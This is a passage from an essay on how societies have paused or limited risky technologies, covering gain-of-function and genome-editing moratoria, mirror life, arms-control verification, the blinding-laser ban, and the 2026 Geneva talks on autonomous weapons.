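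In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause to allow time for discussion, but it lasted a year. Meanwhile the board reversed its advice on both papers, though only by a majority on one of them, and the journals published both. In January 2013 the researchers declared the pause over, except in countries that had not yet decided on their rules, such as the United States. The researchers whose work had caused the alarm had decided both when to stop and when to resume, and they had already finished the experiments that worried people most.

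In the summer of 2014, staff at one federal laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax, and another found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the White House suspended new funding for certain gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the dispute is about experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people. The suspension initially stopped 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten. It ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a procedure for reviewing such work before funding it. Reviewers later approved projects from both Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories.

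The covid-19 pandemic revived the dispute because some people suspected, without proof, that it had begun with a laboratory accident. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until they had a new policy. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, turned the suspension into a ban with no end date.

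The ban covers research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or reviving an extinct one. If a project only might produce such an outcome, an independent board must review it first. Researchers must classify their own proposals in writing, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures.

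Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed this research, welcomed the policy, and his *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) says it prohibits experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The American microbiologists' society replied that the broad definitions would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. They disagree partly about the harm of waiting, because if the experiments help to produce vaccines or warn of pandemics, stopping them could also lead to deaths.

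### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing makes changes to the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm that later generations can inherit. In March 2015 two groups of scientists urged colleagues not to use it to make babies. One group included Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter. That December the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed, but they did not call this a moratorium. In 2017 a committee of the American national academies said that trials might be acceptable in future for serious diseases, under strict conditions.

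In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the next year. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none stopped him or warned the public. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

Eric Lander and 17 colleagues, again including Berg, responded in March 2019 by proposing that governments pledge not to allow such births for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Baltimore thought a formal moratorium would be too rigid. Many governments had already gone further. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though five of these allowed for exceptions. They found no country that expressly permitted it. In May 2025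 three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. A few American start-ups have since raised private money for research on embryo editing.

### Why some pauses held

| Pause | Called by | Who was bound | What ended it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Eleven American scientists | Volunteers | Agreement at Asilomar on containment | NIH guidelines |
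| Bird flu, 2012–13 | 39 flu researchers | Those who signed | The researchers' own decision | Review of proposals by funders |
| Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | White House | Recipients of federal money | A new review procedure | Case-by-case approval |
| Gain-of-function, since 2025 | President Trump | Recipients of federal money | Still in force | Funding ban from 2026 |
| Heritable genome editing, since 2015 | Scientists and summit organisers | Volunteers, and everyone in countries with a legal ban | Still in force, but broken by 2018 | National laws |

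The pauses that held involved few laboratories. In 1974 the people who could make recombinant DNA mostly knew one another and relied on one another for materials. By 2018 thousands of laboratories could edit genes, so one scientist who disagreed was enough to break the pause.

The NIH also had leverage because it funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold money from anyone who ignored its guidelines. Chinese investigators said that He Jiankui, by contrast, had raised his own funds and evaded supervision.

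It also helped that biologists lost little by waiting. The recombinant DNA pause lasted seven months, and they had plenty of other experiments to do. Society also lost little by waiting for edited babies, since most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested instead. But a pause can still fail if one scientist has much to lose by waiting, as He Jiankui did because he expected to become famous by being first.

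With so few cases, it is hard to tell which of these conditions mattered most. A short pause also gives people less time to break it.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each. Mirror life, which nobody has made, would be built from the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, and published a 299-page technical report. They argued that predators, immune systems and most antibiotics might fail to recognise or stop a mirror bacterium, which could then cause lethal infections in many species. They thought such a bacterium was at least a decade away. Several of them had previously had the long-term goal of making mirror organisms, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.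 One was Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had received public money for early work towards a mirror cell but did not continue the work. Scientists who give up their own goal are more credible than people with nothing to lose, but they could still be wrong about the biology.

Scientists and policy experts have since met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 and in Singapore in September 2026. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* described the risks of mirror molecules as low but those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high". The board called for a global forum to agree on red lines. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium.

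The research organisation RAND has published several papers on mirror life. In *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (2026), Parker, Crawford and colleagues wrote at the end of July that governments had not yet set out policy responses. Three days earlier, the American government had published its ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers the creation of mirror organisms, but mentions it only in a six-word footnote. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in ten to 30 years. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that a sufficiently powerful AI model could shorten that time considerably.

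RAND's proposed strategy, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, departs from the approach taken at Asilomar in 1975, where biologists expected to start cautiously and adjust the rules as they learned. RAND's researchers think that approach would offer little protection against mirror life, because the first successful experiment might already be impossible to contain. They recommend that the United States work with China on shared restraint and promise not to develop mirror life even if it suspects others of doing so. This reverses the reasoning behind the Manhattan Project, but it makes sense if a mirror organism would endanger its makers as much as everyone else. A government that believed it could control the organism might reason differently.

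Some scientists are unconvinced by warnings about mirror life. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, said researchers were nowhere near making a mirror organism and nobody knew whether one could survive outside very controlled conditions. Another respondent did not take the threat seriously at all, because no one had come close to making mirror life. In 2025 Ting Zhu, a Chinese biologist whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* that a complete mirror organism was far beyond current abilities and that fear of it should not stop useful research.

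The sceptics are right that much of the warning about mirror life is extrapolation, and nobody could fully test it without making a mirror organism. The remoteness of mirror life is a poor reason to delay an agreement, though, since scientists give up least before anyone has spent years pursuing it. The sceptics have a stronger objection to restrictions on mirror molecules, which already have medical uses. Etelcalcetide, a drug for some dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of amino acids in the mirror-image form, which life rarely uses.

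Scientists have not agreed on how early in mirror-life research a prohibition should begin. A ban that applied only just before the organism was finished would leave little time to react, but an early one would block useful drugs and much ordinary synthetic biology. The Straits Times article proposes closer scrutiny as projects combine more of the abilities needed for a self-replicating organism. Funders could apply much of this scrutiny through grant conditions, but many of those conditions do not cover privately funded work, and no binding international rule prohibits making mirror life.

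## When societies act before a catastrophe

How early to restrict mirror life is an example of a general problem that the British researcher David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, governments can still change its course but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him as saying that by the time the harm is apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

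When Leo Szilard proposed secrecy about nuclear research in 1935, he had no evidence that a chain reaction was possible. By the time the danger of an atomic bomb was obvious, the American government had already built one.

Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options available, so that nobody depends on a single one, and favoring systems made of many small units over those made of a few huge ones, because this makes mistakes easier to correct. Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but undervalue this advice.

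*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that the dilemma is often milder than it sounds, because a new technology may do harm in a familiar way. For example, regulators can find out how the exhaust gases from a new kind of engine would affect people's lungs before the engine arrives. Aviation and nuclear power also have good safety records, according to the article, because engineers built in several layers of protection. Societies have found it harder to manage newly discovered kinds of harm, harm that depends on how people react to a technology, and loosely defined capabilities that spread widely.

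Even in the easier cases, regulators have often acted late. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before governments began to clean them up. The article acknowledges that catching up works only if the early damage is neither sudden nor irreversible, so it would not work after a nuclear war.

### Near misses and the Cuban Missile Crisis

A focusing event can suddenly make a danger obvious to people who had ignored it. The political scientist Thomas Birkland also requires that policymakers and the public learn of the event at about the same time, which makes it hard for officials to play it down. A near miss is the least harmful kind, because people see the danger without suffering the disaster.

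In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba, and President Kennedy blockaded the island. After nearly two weeks, Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

The Cuban missile crisis led most directly to the hotline. Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive, and in June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link. The partial test ban followed in August, after five years of talks. In October the UN General Assembly called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty made this binding in 1967. The same year, Latin American governments signed a treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of their region. Brazil had proposed this at the UN shortly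 before the Americans discovered the missiles in Cuba, but the crisis gave its neighbours an obvious reason to support it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is harder to attribute to the crisis. China had tested a bomb in 1964, and Cameron argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance.

Most of these proposals predated the Cuban missile crisis, which gave leaders a reason to act on them. But the crisis also convinced Soviet leaders that they had been too weak, and they increased their force of intercontinental missiles from a few dozen in 1962 to more than 1,000 by the end of the decade.

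A near miss cannot change public opinion if it stays secret. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The public did not hear about this until the 1990s. When people do know about a near miss, it may reassure them. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people judged the manager of a space mission that had escaped failure by luck about as favourably as one whose mission had gone well.

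### Why monitoring can prevent an agreement

Even frightened governments may be unable to agree on limits. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out that two rivals who each build 100 more missiles may end up poorer but no safer, so both should prefer an agreement not to build them. The usual explanation for the lack of such agreements is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state could remove this fear by admitting enough inspectors, but that it often refuses because inspectors looking for hidden weapons would also learn other things, such as where its defences are weak.

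Monitoring therefore has to meet two requirements. It must be likely enough to detect cheating that the inspected state does not try it, but it must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. If *d* is the probability of detecting cheating, an agreement is possible only when:

*d* needed to deter cheating ≤ highest *d* that is safe for the inspected state

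The full model has many rounds of bargaining, but a simplified version with invented numbers shows the main idea. Suppose a state gains 60 points if it cheats undetected and loses 40 if its rival catches it. If *d* is the chance of being caught, cheating stops being worthwhile when (1 − *d*) × 60 = *d* × 40, so the rival needs a 60% chance of detecting it.

The rival's own satellites and spies already give it a 20% chance of detecting cheating, and it values the agreement at 30 points. Inspections can raise that chance, but each added percentage point also gives the rival military secrets worth half a point. Inspections can therefore add 60 percentage points (30 ÷ 0.5) before the rival would rather break the agreement than keep it. The highest safe level of detection is 80%, and an agreement is possible.

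| Invented situation | Detection needed | Detection without inspections | Value of secrets per extra point | Highest safe detection | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit civilian reactors | 60% | 20% | 0.5 | 80% | Yes |
| Inspectors visit military bases | 60% | 20% | 1 | 50% | No |
| Military bases, with better satellites | 60% | 40% | 1 | 70% | Yes |
| As above, but a caught cheater loses only 10 points | 86% | 40% | 1 | 70% | No |

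If satellites alone gave a 60% chance of detection, the two states would not need inspections. If inspections revealed only cheating, some agreement would be possible however strong the temptation to cheat, because even perfect monitoring would be safe.

The last row of the table reflects a complaint by NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, that the US government is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect negotiations. Monitoring cannot deter a government that expects no serious consequences if its rival catches it cheating.

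Coe and Vaynman's most persuasive evidence comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, but it was also helping Saddam Hussein's opponents try to overthrow him. To get that proof, inspectors had to enter his palaces and question the security office that both hid the programmes and protected him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, but American officials took Saddam's obstruction of the inspections as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

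Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They did not limit armies or air forces, because conscripts and civilian aircraft could quickly be put to military use and only inspectors could have checked compliance. Britain refused such inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. If France had known this, it would have had less faith in Britain's promise to defend it.

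During the Cold War, a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but a similar agreement succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting any missile-related site at any time, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

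Coe and Vaynman explain well why governments that want an agreement may fail to get one. The arms races they discuss account for almost 40% of the world's military spending in the past two centuries, but monitoring problems did not necessarily cause all of it. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that before deciding how to enforce an agreement, one has to ask why adversaries would negotiate at all. In 1946, for instance, inspections were an obstacle to the Baruch Plan, but the American and Soviet governments also both wanted the bomb.

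Formal verification is rare outside the nuclear field. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements since the Second World War that require it, but only two other major ones, on chemical weapons and on conventional forces in Europe. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the ban on biological weapons still has no such system because many governments and companies are involved, the ability to do the research has spread around the world, and most of the technology also has peaceful uses.

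### What makes a limit desirable and feasible

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to control weapons from ancient India to the present. In their account, states want to limit a weapon when its horribleness seems to outweigh its military value. A weapon may seem horrible because it causes needless suffering, kills civilians indiscriminately or threatens political stability. Whether a limit is feasible depends on four things:

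- whether the line between permitted and forbidden conduct is clear;
- whether armed forces can actually stay on the right side of it;
- whether states can tell if others are complying;
- how many states have to agree.

Scharre and Lamberth think military value matters most, but like Price and Tannenwald, they reject the view that states ban only useless weapons. States banned gas even though it at least slows enemy soldiers by forcing them to fight in masks. Scharre and Lamberth also find that whether an agreement is legally binding makes little difference, because in war fear of retaliation restrains armies more than the law does.

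Rules on submarine warfare broke down because navies could not follow them in practice. In 1899 Russia proposed banning submarines, but other governments refused, and many delegates thought submarines would be useful only for coastal defence. In 1930 and 1936 states agreed that a submarine had to warn a merchant ship and ensure the crew's safety before sinking it. But a submarine on the surface was easy to ram or shell, and it had no room for another ship's crew. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Germany ordered its submarines to obey the rules, but it began relaxing the order within weeks. In 1941 the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

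Governments may not consider limiting a weapon until somebody asks them to. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter studied how humanitarian organisations choose their issues. She found that a few leading groups, such as the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, act as gatekeepers. If they take up concerns about a weapon, smaller groups and sympathetic governments tend to follow, but if they decline, even a serious problem may get little attention.

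The leading groups decide which weapons to campaign against based partly on the harm a weapon does, but also on whether the issue fits their mandate, who is proposing it and which other organisations are already involved. They campaigned against land mines, for example, but did not take up depleted uranium ammunition in the same way. Scientists who recognise a danger early may therefore need to persuade one of these groups before they can persuade a government.

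### Environmental modification and blinding lasers

Between 1967 and 1972 the United States secretly seeded clouds over South-East Asia to wash out enemy supply routes. After journalists reported this, members of Congress demanded a ban on using the weather as a weapon. The American government renounced hostile use of the environment in 1972 and later drafted a treaty with the Soviet Union. The UN General Assembly approved the Environmental Modification Convention in December 1976, and it opened for signature in May 1977.

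The convention prohibits hostile changes to the environment that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". The negotiators understood "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean several months, or about a season. An army could therefore argue that a brief attempt to make rain over one road was still legal.

States prohibited blinding lasers before armies had used them widely. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue in 1986, and the Red Cross began holding expert meetings in 1989. In 1995 Human Rights Watch, which Carpenter counts with the Red Cross as a leading organisation, published a report on American laser weapons. The United States dropped its opposition that September, and in October states adopted a protocol banning lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances or to dazzle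 an enemy temporarily.

Both prohibitions have held so far, perhaps because the weapons had little military value. This explanation fits weather modification well. Nobody could show that cloud seeding had made much difference to the war, and commanders could not count on it to produce rain where and when they needed it.

This argument is less convincing for blinding lasers. In 1995 the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people, but it cancelled the purchase in the same month that states adopted the ban. A Chinese company was also offering a blinding laser for sale. Scharre and Lamberth think that such weapons would have military value and that many armed forces could make them. Still, armies gave up little, because they could dazzle or shoot the soldiers they would otherwise have blinded.

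A weapon that matters little when states ban it might have become more important later. After twenty years of work on blinding lasers, armies might have found new uses for them and would have had officers whose careers depended on them. An early ban prevents this, which is the advantage of acting during the first stage of Collingridge's dilemma, but nobody can predict at that stage how the technology will develop. Scharre and Lamberth therefore think early bans work better when they are based on a weapon's intended purpose, as the laser protocol is, than when they depend on technical details.

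### Eight cases compared

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, mostly about how each case looked at the time.

| Case | Military value | Verifiability | Number of actors | Clarity of the line | Substitutes | Prior harm | Scientists' unity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1936 | High | High; sinkings were visible | Several navies | Low; legal only after a warning | Few | Very high | Little involved | Collapsed in war |
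| International control of atomic energy, 1946 | Very high | Low without intrusive inspections | Chiefly two states | High on paper | None | Very high | Fairly high in America | No agreement |
| Atmospheric nuclear tests, 1963 | Moderate | High | Three original parties | High | Underground tests | Moderate | Low | Held among its members |
| Missile defences, 1972 | Doubtful | High, by satellite | Two states | Fairly high | More offensive missiles | None | Fairly high in America | Held for 30 years |
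| Biological weapons, 1972 | Disputed | Low | Many states | Moderate; research is dual-use | Nuclear weapons, for some | Moderate | High in the West | Soviet Union cheated |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Not the issue | Moderate; most researchers knew one another | Few laboratories | Fairly high | Other experiments | None | Fairly high | Held until guidelines replaced it |
| Environmental modification, 1977 | Low | Moderate | Chiefly two states | Low | Conventional weapons | Slight | Fairly high | No known serious breach |
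| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Moderate | Moderate | Many states | High | Dazzling lasers, guns | Very little | Little public dispute | Has held so far |

Societies sometimes restrained a technology before it caused a disaster. The American and Soviet governments limited missile defences before any had been used in war, and Sundaram notes that biologists paused recombinant DNA research before anyone had done the potentially dangerous experiments. A disaster did not guarantee restraint, either. Submarines had killed thousands of civilians in the First World War, and the negotiators of 1946 knew what had happened at Hiroshima.

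Restraint seems to depend more on whether those who must hold back can get most of what they want another way. They could under the test ban and the ozone treaty, and armies could do without blinding lasers. The two clearest failures involved weapons that governments could not easily replace. But the availability of substitutes is hard to separate from military value, because a weapon is less valuable if another can do the same job.

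Agreement among scientists is less closely connected to the results. The 1946 talks failed despite fairly broad agreement among American scientists, and the test ban succeeded without it. Agreement probably mattered most for recombinant DNA, because scientists themselves had to comply.

Eight cases are too few to establish how much each of these seven conditions matters, since even simple yes-or-no conditions could combine in 128 ways. Hindsight may also distort the ratings, because people who know that states gave up a weapon may be too quick to assume it was useless.

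The choice of cases is a further problem. Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts at control and rate only six as outright failures, although they say arms control is the exception rather than the rule. They could list only attempts that left some record, and for most weapons nobody has seriously tried to get a ban. Their list is therefore weak evidence of the chances of controlling a new weapon.

A few cases can still disprove a sweeping claim. The laser protocol refutes the idea that states never ban a weapon until it has done great harm. Detailed records can also show why a particular government acted as it did, as the recordings of Saddam Hussein do. But neither kind of evidence is enough to estimate how likely governments are to control the next dangerous technology in time.

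## AI researchers and rules for autonomous weapons

Roboticists and computer scientists have campaigned since 2009 for international rules on autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. Most governments now say they want such rules, but there is still no treaty.

### From a committee of four to an open letter

In September 2009 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. People still piloted armed drones remotely, but the four expected armies to let software make more of the pilot's decisions.

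A committee of academics could not put autonomous weapons on governments' agendas by itself. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in 2012 and helped launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. Diplomats held their first meeting on the subject in Geneva in 2014. This sequence fits Charli Carpenter's finding that a weapon gets attention once a leading humanitarian organisation takes it up.

In July 2015, AI researchers published an open letter at a conference in Buenos Aires, calling for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". More than 4,000 researchers in AI and robotics eventually signed it. They argued that such weapons were years rather than decades away and that, because they needed no rare materials, they would become cheap and reach terrorists and dictators. They also feared that the weapons would turn the public against AI.

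The signatories knew better than most people what software would soon be able to do. But their argument that autonomous weapons would be cheap also counts against a ban, because a weapon that anyone can make from ordinary parts is hard to control.

### Google's weapons pledge

Some researchers also pressured their employers. In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to find people and vehicles in drone footage. Human analysts used the results, so Maven was not an autonomous weapon, but employees feared it would help the armed forces choose whom to kill. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter saying Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned.

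That June Google announced it would not renew the contract. It also published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. The protesters had unusual leverage because skilled AI engineers were scarce and the contract was a tiny part of Google's business. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, much as the missile-defence programme of the 1980s went ahead with other researchers.

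Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments with national security. Hassabis had signed the 2015 letter. The two positions would be compatible if he wanted a treaty that bound everyone but doubted that one company should hold back alone. Google's competitors had begun to accept military work, so the pledge was costing it more business than in 2018. Its staff also had less leverage, and in 2024 the company dismissed about fifty people after protests against a contract with the Israeli government.

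### What a treaty would prohibit

Most campaigners no longer ask for a ban on every autonomous weapon. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations call for a protocol that would prohibit some systems and regulate the others. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, wants to ban weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control and weapons that target people, according to the Turkish outlet Anews.

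The reason for the first ban is that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. A commander can hardly do either if she cannot predict what the weapon will do.

The second ban would apply even to predictable weapons. A sensor may recognise the shape of a person holding a rifle, but recognising that the person is wounded or trying to surrender is much harder.

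Other systems would stay legal within limits. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles attacks objects in a small area for a short time, and a sailor can turn it off. Rules could set similar limits on other weapons.

### The case against new law

Opponents of a treaty point out that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. The law bars an army from using any weapon that it cannot use without attacking civilians indiscriminately, even if no treaty mentions that weapon.

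The United States set out a fuller case against new legal limits in a working paper of 4 November 2026, which the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 described in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). It said that nobody had shown a need for such limits and that autonomous functions, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians. It preferred a non-binding document, which governments could apply without waiting for ratification and revise as the technology changed.

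Some roboticists see possible benefits in autonomous weapons. Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology has long argued that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel neither fear nor anger. He has nevertheless supported a moratorium until they can.

Whether autonomous weapons protect civilians depends heavily on where armies use them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon correctly identifies 99% of fighters and mistakes 1% of civilians for fighters. Around a trench with 990 fighters and ten civilians, it would attack about 980 fighters and probably no civilians. In a town with ten fighters and 990 civilians, an equally accurate weapon would attack about ten of each, so about half of its victims would be civilians.

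Existing law would forbid the attack on the town if the commander knew these figures, but she may not know them. A specific rule is more useful than a general duty that courts apply afterwards, because she could learn from it in advance where she may use the weapon. The American argument is stronger on flexibility, since a treaty written around today's sensors might become outdated.

### How the Geneva talks work

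Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. States add protocols on particular weapons to this framework treaty, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that join it.

The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection defeats a proposal. A state that wants no rule can keep objecting, and states that want one often weaken their own text to satisfy everybody. But military powers are more willing to take part in talks where they cannot be outvoted, and even under majority voting they could refuse to join a protocol they disliked.

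An expert group began formal talks in 2017. In September 2026 it agreed on "elements" for a possible instrument, but could not agree on what to prohibit. The elements call for a responsible chain of human command, limits on the targets, duration and area of an operation, and a way to switch weapons off where feasible. They also rule out transferring responsibility to a machine. *Росія не зняла заперечень*, from the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and got it to drop a requirement that a human check AI-chosen targets before a strike.

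### The review conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with these elements. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted binding rules by the end of the year. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which needs only a majority to act, had voted 163 to five to call on the parties to negotiate an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China was one of nine countries that abstained.

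The main proposals in Geneva, as 日本時事新聞 sets them out, differed on the schedule as well as on legal force:

| Proposal | Intended result | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Compromise in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
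| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, followed the wording through the last night. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) writes that at about two on Saturday morning, under the draft, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions had been removed.

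Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. But Antena 3's Romanian report *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* cites diplomats quoted by the Guardian, who said Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks while the Americans had looked for a compromise. The report adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement, so Russia's veto may have spared other governments from having to openly refuse a binding one.

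The expert group must now write the instrument itself, which goes beyond its previous mandate, and recommend in 2028 whether to make it a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that the possibility of binding law was "still open", according to Anews. The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are accurate, but the experts also work by consensus, so the states that prevented negotiations in 2026 can block a recommendation in 2028.

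### Can a third of states start a cascade?

Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that a norm rarely spreads quickly before about a third of states have adopted it. The 163 states that voted for negotiations are 84% of the UN's members. If a third were enough to make a norm spread quickly, this one should have started to do so long ago. In December 2024 the General Assembly had already passed a milder resolution, which asked for consultations, by 166 votes to three.

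This is good evidence against treating a third of states as a trigger, but Finnemore and Sikkink described it only as a minimum, and several of the critical states, those that make these weapons, voted no. Voting for negotiations is also much easier than adopting a norm, since a government can do it without giving up any weapon or accepting any inspection. The vote shows that many states would like a rule, but it is weaker evidence of how many would bind themselves to it.

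The opponents also have more to lose than they had with blinding lasers. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that chooses its own target can continue without it. Armies therefore have no good substitute for autonomy in some situations where they most want it. According to activists cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), armed drones have already struck targets independently in some conflicts, though not on a wide scale.

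The majority could still negotiate a treaty elsewhere. Supporters of a land-mine ban did so in 1997, after the Convention had produced only weak restrictions, and states banned cluster munitions the same way in 2008. Such a treaty would properly test the cascade theory, because states would have to join it and change their conduct. 日本時事新聞 objects that it would bind countries like Japan while leaving their neighbours' weapons unregulated. That is a serious drawback, although a treaty can also press states outside it to justify themselves, as the mine ban did.

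### American and Chinese statements on human control

The largest military powers have been more willing to endorse human control in general terms. At a meeting in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. They gave up little, since neither leader had an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war, and they did not agree on a way to check compliance.

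A broader understanding followed while the diplomats were meeting in Geneva. Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

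Neither government published a text of the understanding, and their accounts differ. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, and it did not mention weapons. The leaders did publish a declaration with Vladimir Putin that day, on nuclear war and other subjects. The Korea Times' article on it, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), mentions AI only in reporting Trump's remark that he and Xi thought guardrails were good.

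Even Bessent's version would leave most of the Geneva dispute unsettled. A drone that kills one soldier is probably not a "major" action, and a human can be "involved" by approving a list of targets hours earlier. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, writes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Still, both governments evidently find it useful to endorse human control, and campaigners can quote those endorsements when either government resists defining it.

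### Verification and the work left for researchers

Recent papers call for technical work from AI researchers as well as signatures. In 2024 Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues argued at a leading machine-learning conference that autonomous weapons would make wars politically easier to start, because fewer of the attacker's soldiers would die. They asked people developing military AI to be cautious and open about it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for the profession to take a leading part in arms control.

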